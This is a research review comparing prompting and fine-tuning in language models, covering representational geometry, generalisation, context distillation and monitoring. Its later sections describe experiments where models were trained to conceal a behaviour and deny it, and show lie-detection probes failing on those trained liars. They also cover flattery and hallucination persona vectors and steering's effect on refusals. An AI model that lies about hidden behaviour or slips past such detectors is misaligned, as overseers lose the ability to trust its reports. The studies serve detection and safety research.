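Without the first premise, a difference in geometry might only mean that one method works better. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar answers. Two versions of a model can each get 65 per cent of questions right, yet on up to 70 per cent of the questions only one of them is right. In Confavreux and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy but different errors and different levels of confidence. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the versions only on inputs that both answer in the same way and with similar confidence.

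Even then, the representations may differ in ways that don't matter for the task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that two models that do the same task need to preserve only the information relevant to it, so they can discard different irrelevant details. In the emotion task, one method might preserve a sentence's topic and another might lose it, even though both identify the emotion in the same way.

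### Rotations and frozen weights

Whether the second premise holds depends on the measure. Suppose a model represents one input as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), and the next layer takes the dot product of each vector with the weights (2, 1). The outputs are 2 and 1. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each has a cosine similarity of 0 with its original, as if they were unrelated. But if we rotate the weights too, from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the outputs are still 2 and 1.

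*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a whole language model can also be rotated in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged for any text. According to *ARO* (2026), the outputs match exactly only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the output layer. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers with the same architecture differ by such a rotation. Raw cosines between separately trained models can therefore be misleading.

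This explanation is much weaker when the weights are frozen. With the original weights (2, 1), the rotated vectors give outputs of 1 and −2 instead of 2 and 1. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms that a rotation without matching changes to later weights alters what a transformer computes. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so if it rotates the representations, the later layers receive a different input.

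Full fine-tuning could in principle rotate the representations and the weights together. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* extends its hypothesis to different stages of a single training run. LoRA is less able to make such rotations. For most rotations of a 4,096-dimensional space, the next weight matrix would have to change in thousands of directions, but a rank-8 update can change it in only 8. If the embeddings and output layer stay frozen, they also fix the coordinates at both ends of the model.

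Rotation can't explain most of the differences between prompting and fine-tuning. Manifold capacity, intrinsic dimension, clusters and CKA all depend on how the points lie relative to one another or to the origin, which a rotation preserves.

A different weakness of these measures is that they can pick up features the model ignores. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) showed that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the network's function affects its representations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. The patterns of similarity between inputs could be almost unrelated in two networks with exactly the same function, and very similar in networks with different functions.

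For example, suppose a model represents three inputs by the numbers 1, 1 and −1, and its output depends on this number. Suppose training then adds a second number, 10, −10 and 10 for the three inputs, which the output layer ignores. The first two inputs were at the same point and are now 20 apart, while the first and third are still 2 apart. A clustering method would group the first with the third, even though the model still gives the first two the same answer.

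Freezing the weights doesn't solve this problem, because a prompt can also add information that later layers don't use. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

### Structure in the representations that the model may not use

A feature's share of the variation in a representation can differ greatly from its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complex. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the complex one about 5 per cent. By a common similarity measure, the network looked much like one trained only on the simple feature and very unlike one trained only on the complex feature.

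Experiments on graph tracing raise the same question in language models. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "milk" on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the words visited by a random walk, which moved to an adjacent word at each step, and the model had to continue with a valid neighbour. As the walk grew longer, the model's average representations of the words formed a similar grid. Park and colleagues concluded that this reorganisation allowed the model to do the task.

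Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction circuit can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, and this is always a valid step. The circuit combines previous-token heads with induction heads. Arditi switched off 32 heads at a time in a four-by-four grid task:

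| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the representations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Clear |
| Random heads | 85% | Not reported |
| Induction heads | 40% | Still present |
| Previous-token heads | 30% | Disrupted |

Without induction heads, the model kept the grid but lost much of its ability to do the task. The grid may be a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's vector with a neighbour's. Arditi reproduced the grid by starting with random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors.

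A line of four words, A, B, C and D, shows why this works. Suppose their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. One round of mixing adds the average of a word's neighbors to its vector, so A becomes A + B and B becomes B + (A + C)/2. The new vector for A has a cosine of 0.87 with the new vector for B, 0.29 with the one for C and 0 with the one for D. The geometry now reflects the words' order, although nothing has used that order to make a prediction. However, this model doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

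In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B could use the structure they had encoded. They placed the walk either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. The models reliably continued the walk when it was in their own reply, where they could continue it immediately. When it was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, and accuracy was much worse. Yet the words' representations reflected the grid at least as well when the walk was in the user's message.

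They also gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40 per cent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so those models could learn the rule when they had the grid in a usable form. The words' representations also reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the encoded structure largely "inert".

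The failure after formatting tokens also fits Arditi's account, because the last token is no longer a word from the walk that an induction head can look up. In both accounts, finding the grid in the words' vectors doesn't show that the model uses it to answer.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found some evidence that the model uses information about the graph. They gave Llama 3.1 8B walks through either a grid or a ring and copied the last token's vector from one run into the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for one graph's neighbours. But a late vector may already contain the next words that induction heads have found, so the result doesn't show that the model used a map of the graph.

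Their steering experiment is harder to explain that way. They averaged the difference between grid and ring vectors over many contexts and added it to new ring contexts. This recovered about 45 per cent of the shift towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length and vectors calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Steering was much less effective for transitions the model hadn't seen in its context. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and knowledge of the overall structure operate together.

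Hosseini and colleagues provide further evidence that Gemma 2 27B can do more than copy pairs. They gave each location on a hidden grid four related words and removed some word pairs from the walk. The model still favoured these unseen but valid transitions over invalid ones, apparently by generalising from other words at the same locations. Geometry alone could not show how much of the performance came from copying, because both accounts predict a grid in the representations.

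### Different contexts change geometry differently

The same Gemma 2 study shows why treating prompting as one mechanism is risky. In walks through a grid of 36 words, longer contexts straightened the path of the middle-layer representations, reduced its effective dimension, and stretched it more along one direction.

In few-shot prompts, the path through the repeated template became straighter, but not all other parts of the text followed this pattern. When the task was to name a country's capital, the path through the question became less straight after the first example, and the path through the answer showed no consistent change. With riddles, the path through the list of choices became straighter by the eighth example, while the path through the answer became less straight.

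A comparison between "prompting" and fine-tuning could therefore give opposite results depending on the task and the tokens it used. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't intervene on the geometry, so their results can't show that straightening causes better predictions or that each pattern comes from a separate mechanism.

Circuit studies give more direct support for multiple mechanisms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced four sparse circuits, including an induction circuit, in small two-layer transformers. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, 2025) used interventions to follow information through Gemma 2 2B on five few-shot tasks. They found that the lower layers build a representation of each example, influenced by the examples before it, and that the model then combines these representations to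 infer the task.

If demonstrations alone can involve several mechanisms, a geometric difference between one kind of prompt and one fine-tuned model doesn't show that prompting in general works differently from fine-tuning.

### Training a model's geometry directly

Zeng and Wang tried to test the causal role of geometry by training a model to have a particular arrangement of representations (*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, June 2026). In their task, a model saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf", chose left or right, and then saw the outcome. Occasionally, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning.

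After one error, a model that had learned this structure could reverse its answers for the other words before seeing them under the new rule, whereas a model that had learned each word separately would have to make a new error for each. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first opportunity to reverse an answer in this way was significantly above chance.

They sorted the representations into eight conditions by rule, correct response and outcome, each of which had two possible values. For each of the four combinations of response and outcome, they calculated how far and in which direction the average vector moved when the rule changed. They then trained LoRA updates to make these four movements parallel, and did the same for changes in response and outcome.

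For instance, if the rule change moved one combination by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), the cosine between the movements would be 0 and the training loss would be high. If it moved both by (1, 0), they would add nothing to the loss. The loss didn't include next-word prediction.

Behaviour changed substantially. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the share of sessions that showed inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. Accuracy on the first opportunity rose from 45 to 63 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent. The effect depended on which layers the training constrained:

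| Constrained layers | Gain in accuracy on the first opportunity |
|---|---|
| Lower | 4.8 points, not significant |
| Middle | 16.6 points |
| Higher | 20.6 points |
| All | 17.8 points |

This is good evidence that training aimed at a model's geometry can change its behaviour. The weak effect in the lower layers also makes it unlikely that just any LoRA training on these sequences would have done the same.

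The result is weaker evidence that the parallel arrangement itself caused the improvement, because training used the correct rule and response for every trial. To separate "left" from "right" consistently just before answering, the model had to work out the correct response, which is the task itself. Zeng and Wang report no control with the same labels but a different target arrangement, or with the same arrangement but shuffled labels. Either control would help separate the effect of the geometry from the effect of the information in the labels.

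Ordinary fine-tuning on task sequences raised the share of sessions with inference much further, to 76.1 per cent. Its parallelism score was 0.64 across all layers, whereas constraining the higher layers produced a score of about 0.87 in those layers. The comparison is rough because the scores cover different layers, but it suggests that more parallel representations don't always mean better inference. The experiment compared models before and after training, so it can't show that two methods with different geometry must solve a task differently.

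### Standards for comparing adapted models

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explanations should target the change between two models. A feature that seems important in a fine-tuned model may have been just as important before fine-tuning. Their framework also treats prompting as a change, so a researcher could start from one model and compare the change a prompt causes with the change fine-tuning causes.

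In their worked example, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on bad medical advice and a second copy on correct advice as a placebo. On 93 prompts about urgent symptoms, the original model recommended urgent care 29 per cent of the time. This rate fell significantly after training on bad advice but did not change significantly after the placebo.

CKA showed that the model's representations had changed most in its last three layers, especially the third from last. This pattern was nearly identical across reworded prompts and three training runs. Copying the original model's representations into the altered model at the third-from-last layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, while copying them at an early layer gave no significant improvement.

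The intervention shows that the changed representations affect the answers, which CKA does not show. But like Kowalyshyn and colleagues' patching, it replaces an entire vector close to the output, after the model has done much of the computation for the next word, so it helps more to locate the difference than to explain it.

The problems in these studies suggest several controls for comparing prompting with fine-tuning:

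| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same examples and similar accuracy, with answers matched item by item | Effects of extra data or better performance |
| Vectors from the same token position, with similar surrounding text | Differences between kinds of token, or text shared by several prompts |
| The same comparison in an untrained model | Patterns that come from the architecture or the measure |
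| At least two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Several geometric measures | Results that depend on one measure's assumptions |
| An intervention on the representations that differ | Structure that the model doesn't use |

The difference between fine-tuning runs is a baseline for judging the other differences. If two fine-tuned versions differ from each other as much as either differs from the prompted model, the geometry gives no reason to treat prompting as a separate mechanism. An untrained model is another baseline, and one comparison with it weakened the claim that demonstrations act like gradient descent.

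Using several measures helps because each ignores different changes. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that some measures compare overall geometry, others individual units, and others the information available to a linear classifier. Disagreement between measures can help identify what changed.

Confavreux and colleagues' study meets the first of these standards better than most, but it leaves the causal question open.

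Even a comparison with all these controls would not settle what counts as a different mechanism. Two prompts can activate the same attention heads, one more strongly than the other, and produce representations that differ in ways that affect the answer. The prompts share a mechanism if we define it by its components, but they might not if we define it by its intermediate states.

### The case for geometric evidence

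Defenders of geometric evidence can reply that a network could have almost any geometry, but most of these geometries are unlikely. Braun and colleagues arranged a linear network's hidden representations for one task in the shape of an elephant, but they also proved that networks robust to small random changes in their weights must use representations that reflect the task. Robustness to noise in the input doesn't guarantee this.

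Theiss and colleagues found a similar result for nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that produce a given function also fixes the geometry, and gives each feature a weight that matches its contribution to the output. Many training methods favour small weights, so the geometry of trained networks may be less arbitrary than in the counterexamples. Both results are for networks with one hidden layer, so they make it more plausible that the same is true of language models, but don't guarantee it.

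Defenders can also point out that most of the counterexamples change the weights, whereas prompts leave them fixed. If two prompts give the final token different vectors just before the output layer, the same weights then act on different inputs. The computation therefore differs, although some of the difference may not affect the answer.

Finally, researchers can use geometry to decide where to intervene. Ciaperoni and colleagues used CKA to choose the layer for their patching experiment, which was much simpler than testing every component. Lampinen and colleagues, similarly practical, treat a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way.

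A researcher could test the early difference between demonstrations and soft prompts by running Llama 3.1 8B with demonstrations and replacing the sentence's vectors around layer 12 with those from a soft-prompt run. The researcher would also have to stop the sentence's later tokens from attending to the demonstrations again, or the model might rebuild what the replacement removed. If accuracy stayed the same, the early reorganisation would be a by-product of reading other sentences. If accuracy fell, and vectors from a different set of demonstrations did not have the same effect, the model would depend on something that demonstrations provide and soft prompts don't.

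## Consequences for generalisation and for control of the model

Differences inside a model matter to users and developers if they change its answers to new inputs, or if they make one kind of adaptation harder to detect or undo than another. Demonstrations and fine-tuning often give similar accuracy on inputs that resemble the examples, but they can differ much more when the model has to use the same information in a new way.

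### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash new facts either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. To provide the same information both ways, they put the whole training set into the prompt instead of a few examples. With the largest datasets, they included only an eighth of the documents because the model handled very long prompts poorly. Many facts appeared in several documents, so the prompt still contained more than an eighth of the facts.

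Most of the facts used invented words, so the model couldn't know them from pretraining. One training sentence was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test was whether the model then assigned a higher probability to "glon are less dangerous than femp" than to "glon are more dangerous than femp".

The largest gap came from a dataset of fictional celebrities that Berglund and colleagues built to study the "reversal curse", the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". The training sentences gave a name and then a description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and four names to choose from. The model was almost always right with the dataset in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, which is far worse than guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions,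 and the fine-tuned model always preferred one of those names.

This may be because next-word prediction on a sentence trains the model to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description. If the sentence is in the prompt, the tokens of the question can attend to both the name and the description, whichever one the question mentions.

Demonstrations of logic gave a similar result. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. It did better than chance after fine-tuning on 69 such pairs, but much better still with the pairs in the prompt.

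The advantage of the prompt had several exceptions:

- It was smaller for the comparisons between invented creatures. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the prompt fell considerably there too.
- In a larger set of facts about 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Related facts may have provided another route to the answer.
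- If the training data gave only a new category's parent category, the model struggled to infer its other properties with either method.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including the deductions.

In another task, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning generally worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but it hardly changed as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning improved.

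Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from its prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to infer what each document implied in combination with all the others, then added the results to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set nearly matched prompting on the celebrity reversals and beat it on many other tests. The added text all followed from the original training data, so that data had in principle contained enough information.

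This doesn't mean the fine-tuned model had learned to reverse facts in general. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied another remedy, which hides parts of a fact and trains the model to restore them. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals from about zero to 45 per cent. Accuracy was zero when the hidden parts never included the name the model later had to produce.

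Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's representations of each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or between two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although a linear test can't rule out a more complex link. Training on written-out inferences might work by teaching the model the reversed sentence as a separate fact.

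### When fine-tuning generalises as well or better

Other comparisons are less favourable to prompts. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could find hidden shortcuts, such as a long part of an expression always being multiplied by zero. On questions about relations between entities, Mistral 7B scored 90.9 per cent with demonstrations and 72.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,600 examples. But on arithmetic, Qwen1.5 7B scored 67.9 per cent with demonstrations and 89.3 per cent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used only one pass over the data, so its scores may understate what it can do.

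Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, criticise that choice and try to compare the two methods at their best. They used artificial languages, whose grammars generate strings of meaningless symbols. Each of 18 models received the same strings either in its prompt or as training data for up to 50 passes of fine-tuning. They counted a model as having learned the language if it gave higher probabilities to new valid strings than to strings with a single error. They scored this by AUC, here the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random invalid one.

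With enough examples, fine-tuning brought every model's score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. In-context learning scores varied widely, and with at most 32 examples they averaged 0.78 for the Qwen models and 0.59 for the Llama 3 models. Fine-tuning was better for most models when the test strings came from the training language. When the researchers changed rules in the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

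These results can be reconciled with the celebrity experiment. Throughout pretraining, a model practises reading a fact in a prompt and answering a question about it, whereas an arbitrary grammar gives it little to reuse. Ghosh and colleagues also found that in-context learning was worst when the language used tokens that the model had rarely seen, which resembles the drop after nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names. In-context learning seems to depend more on what the model learned in pretraining, as the selection view would predict.

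The study also compared which strings were easy or difficult for each method. The methods' scores were similar when both had learned little, but tended to become less correlated as they learned more.

### Changes of wording

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) compared several methods of adapting Qwen2.5 0.5B, using the same 16 examples of simple tasks, such as finding a word's opposite or a country's capital. The methods included demonstrations, gradient training, and having stronger language models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, read and overwrite the model's weights without gradients.

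| Method | Original wording | Question-and-answer wording |
|---|---|---|
| 16 demonstrations | 89.3% | 89% |
| Rank-1 weight update, by gradient descent | 88.2% | 48% |
| Weights edited by Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 13% |

The editor's figure for the original wording covers only its completed runs. LoRA and full fine-tuning also came close to the demonstrations' accuracy in the original wording, with 87.9 and 86.5 per cent. At the final layer, the trained updates shifted the last token's vector in a similar direction to the demonstrations, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.82. Neither similarity indicated that the adaptation would still work if the wording changed.

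The comparison is partly unequal because the researchers could put the demonstrations into the new wording too. In a test with five further wordings, prompts with reworded demonstrations reached 79.9 per cent accuracy, while fine-tuned models, which never saw the new format, scored between 17.1 and 29.8 per cent. Being able to reword the demonstrations is an advantage for someone using prompts, but the result doesn't show that a prompt generalises better from the same text. When the researchers told an editor in advance that they would score it on its average accuracy across four wordings, that average rose from 32 to 78 per cent, and accuracy in the original wording fell from 93 to 84 per cent.

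### Matching the activations of in-context learning

If demonstrations help a model generalise better from a few examples, a developer might try to train their internal effects into the weights. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu first compared prompting with demonstrations to training on the same examples, using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. They recorded the output of the attention part of each layer at the answer tokens. The two methods' outputs were most alike near the first and last layers and differed most in the middle layers.

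Their training method tries to close this gap before ordinary fine-tuning begins:

1. Give the model one training input with the other examples as demonstrations, let it answer, and record the attention outputs at the answer tokens.
2. Give it the same input and answer without the demonstrations, and record the outputs again.
3. Train a LoRA update to make the second set of outputs match the first.
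4. Continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers.

The objective in step 3 is the mean squared error:

loss = average of (a − a*)²

Here a* is a number recorded with the demonstrations, and a is the number at the same place without them. If the numbers are (1, 2) with the demonstrations and (0, 2) without them, the loss is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

With four film reviews from SST-2 as examples, Qwen3 4B gave these results on new reviews:

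| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 85.4% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2% | 0.22 |
| Activation matching only | 82.7% | 0.28 |
| Activation matching, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 0.06 |

Expected calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 75 per cent of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 65 per cent right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A low error makes it safer to use the model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check.

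Across the more than 13,000 models trained in all the experiments, those with activations closer to in-context learning tended to be better calibrated. In the SST-2 row, however, matching alone gave the worst calibration of the four methods.

Matching before fine-tuning also helped on data from other sources. After training on the same four film reviews, the model classified 82.4 per cent of financial news sentences correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent after fine-tuning alone. Demonstrations remained better for some mathematics, however. Given four algebra problems as demonstrations, the model solved 60.4 per cent of new ones, compared with 55.3 per cent after matching and fine-tuning, and 50.4 per cent after fine-tuning alone.

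These improvements are good evidence that the prompted model's activations contain useful information for training, but they don't prove that the trained model then does the task by the same mechanism. A single label provides very little training signal, whereas matching activations provides a target for every layer, so part of the benefit could come from having more to learn from. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 1B scored 28.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 36.1 per cent after a simpler method that trains only on the prompted model's output probabilities, and 37.0 per cent after training on activations and answers together. But on SST-2, the combined training beat training on output probabilities by 11 points.

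Weight updates from ordinary fine-tuning were almost at right angles to those from matching. Models that went through both stages shared about 39 per cent of their update directions with models trained only to match, partly because fine-tuning started from the weights produced by matching. The overlap shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the effect of matching, but it doesn't show that the shared directions produced the better answers.

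A causal test would remove those directions and measure how much accuracy falls. Another control would match activations from demonstrations of an unrelated task. Even if the activations matched perfectly, reading a task from the prompt would still differ causally from having it in the weights.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

*IA2* is related to context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as if it had one. Training brings the next-token probabilities of a student model without the prompt closer to those of a teacher model that is given the prompt. Developers want this because long prompts make every query slower and more expensive, and can reveal confidential instructions.

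Older versions trained the student on text written by the teacher. The student then had no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answer and used the teacher to assess each token. Their measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a student probability q and a teacher probability p for each possible token, it is

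divergence = sum of q × ln(q / p)

If the student gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The divergence is zero if the student and teacher give the same probabilities.

| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
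| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, a grid navigation game | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |

The students did better than the prompted models, so distillation did more than copy the prompt's effect. Practice on many inputs from the same task may have helped. Training sometimes slightly reduced performance on other tasks. On a general test of instruction following, the score of the model trained on the game fell from 67.3 per cent to 66.7 per cent with the new method and to 65.4 per cent with the older one.

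Even when a prompt has been successfully distilled into a model, restoring it may make the model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models in 14 combinations of model and task, then restored the prompts. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 14, and the prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. A developer could therefore make a distilled model worse by adding a system prompt that repeats what it has already learned.

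The exact weight update in Dherin and colleagues' theorem shows how this could happen. In the earlier two-number example, the patched weights turn (1, 0) into (1, 1), as the prompt did. If the prompt is then added again, the patched weights receive (1, 1) and turn it into (1, 2), so the model applies the prompt's effect twice. This is only a possible explanation for the distilled models. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a training objective that never constrains the student's behaviour with the prompt present. They added a penalty for any difference between the student's outputs with and without the prompt. This made the prompt less harmful in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 percentage points on average.

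The equivalence view guarantees a suitable weight update for each token, but a distilled model needs a single update that works for all inputs, and Mazzawi and colleagues' fixed patches could fail when the wording changed. The selection view predicts that distillation is easiest when the prompt only triggers something the model can already do, and harder when it supplies new information.

### Detecting a trained behaviour

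If prompting and training produced a behaviour through the same internal process, a probe that detects the prompted version should also detect the trained one. This would be very useful for safety work, because prompted examples of a behaviour such as lying are easy to make, while examples of a model that has learned to lie are rare.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this at the AI Security Institute. They made 13 versions of two Qwen models that concealed something. One version assumed that the user was a woman, used feminine forms in French translations, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers trained each version with a form of context distillation. They wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the prompted model's responses, had another model make small edits, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses without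 the prompt.

They used the model's written reasoning to check that it believed the opposite of what it said. They then tried three detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities, each trained on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
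| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors on each fine-tuned model, again with prompted lies, so these drops don't come from applying an old detector to representations that fine-tuning may have moved.

The type of lie had also changed, from false answers about trivia to denials of a hidden behaviour. To separate the effect of this change from that of training, the researchers prompted the original models to hide the user's gender. The probe on statements and the classifier of unrelated answers also did poorly on these prompted models, so fine-tuning does not fully explain their failure. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85. Its lower score on the trained models is therefore consistent with an internal difference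 between prompted and trained lying, even when the training copies a prompt.

The failure was also partly due to a misplaced threshold, which had been set on other data. The probe on statements gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75 per cent of the time, well above chance, but its yes-or-no decisions were nearly useless. A developer without known examples of trained lies would have no easy way to reset the threshold.

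A judge model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage.

Probes for other kinds of information transfer better. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that identified which of five concepts a fine-tuned model was hiding, and they worked across different training procedures and prompts. All of these models had learned their secret through fine-tuning, so the result doesn't contradict the failure of probes to transfer from prompted to trained lies. Identifying a concept may also be easier for a probe than detecting whether the model is being honest about it.

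Even a reliable probe may miss a change in behaviour. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that probes distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data, the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgements of chat messages became systematically reversed. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little, so a developer who monitored only the model's representations of the texts would have missed the reversal.

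This result is expected if training mainly changes the readout. When Laubrock copied internal states between versions of the models, copying the states at positions after the text transferred the change from the middle layers onward, but copying the states at the positions of the text did not. A detector for such changes should therefore examine the positions where the model forms its answer.

### Limiting and undoing an adaptation

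Removing a whole adaptation is simple if the developer has kept the original model. The developer can delete a prompt, leave out a soft prompt, or subtract a LoRA update from the weights. It is harder to remove a side effect of fine-tuning, such as a tendency to flatter the user, while keeping what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's representations that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up. *VSPO* (2026) groups them with other work that finds directions by comparing contrasting prompts or examples, and describes using them to monitor changes in a model's personality and to intervene on those changes during or after training. For example, a developer could measure whether fine-tuning is moving representations along the flattery direction.

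Developers can use the vector against a trait in two ways. One is to subtract it from the representations whenever the model writes. The other, preventative steering, is to add it during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose a value of 3 along the flattery direction would best fit the training examples, and the model's own value is 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the value was 3. If the developer adds 3 during training, the value reaches 3 without any change to the weights, and it returns to 0 when the developer stops adding the vector.

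Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models with training data meant to cause flattery or hallucination. Fine-tuning alone raised the traits from between 4 and 34 per cent to between 89 and 100 per cent. Preventative steering reduced them only partly. It had a much larger effect on something else, the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals in a test called HarmBench:

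| Model trained on hallucination data | Hallucination with strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage. With the flattery vector, however, the success rate of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B rose slightly, from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects. Each result comes from a single run.

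These experiments are some evidence that prompts and training use overlapping directions, because a vector from one reduced the effect of the other. But Tang and colleagues did not compare the vector with a random one of the same length, and the vector's larger effect on refusals suggests that it doesn't isolate a single trait.

If the selection view is right, a developer could instead remove the signal that triggers a trained behaviour. Loos and Eberle did this for several behaviours, including misalignment, by swapping caches, but the method worked less well for new capabilities and after stronger training. Removing a trigger leaves the ability in place, so another prompt might bring the behaviour back.

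Another option is to inspect the weights directly. The editors in Skianis and Likas's study often stored a task in a few MLP units, each of which detected the prompt's format and added a task vector in response. In 37 of 47 such runs, these units alone kept at least 90 per cent of the update's accuracy. In another five, the accuracy came from other changes, so deleting the units would not have removed the task. Gradient descent spreads its changes over far more weights, which makes inspection harder.

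### Proposals without a direct test

Other uses of the internal differences are still mostly proposals. Since fine-tuning changes later layers more, a developer might give LoRA a higher rank in those layers. A similar scheme helped slightly in Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most. *IA2* leaves the choice of rank and the matching of selected layers to future work. An obvious experiment would be to match only the middle layers, where the two methods diverge most.

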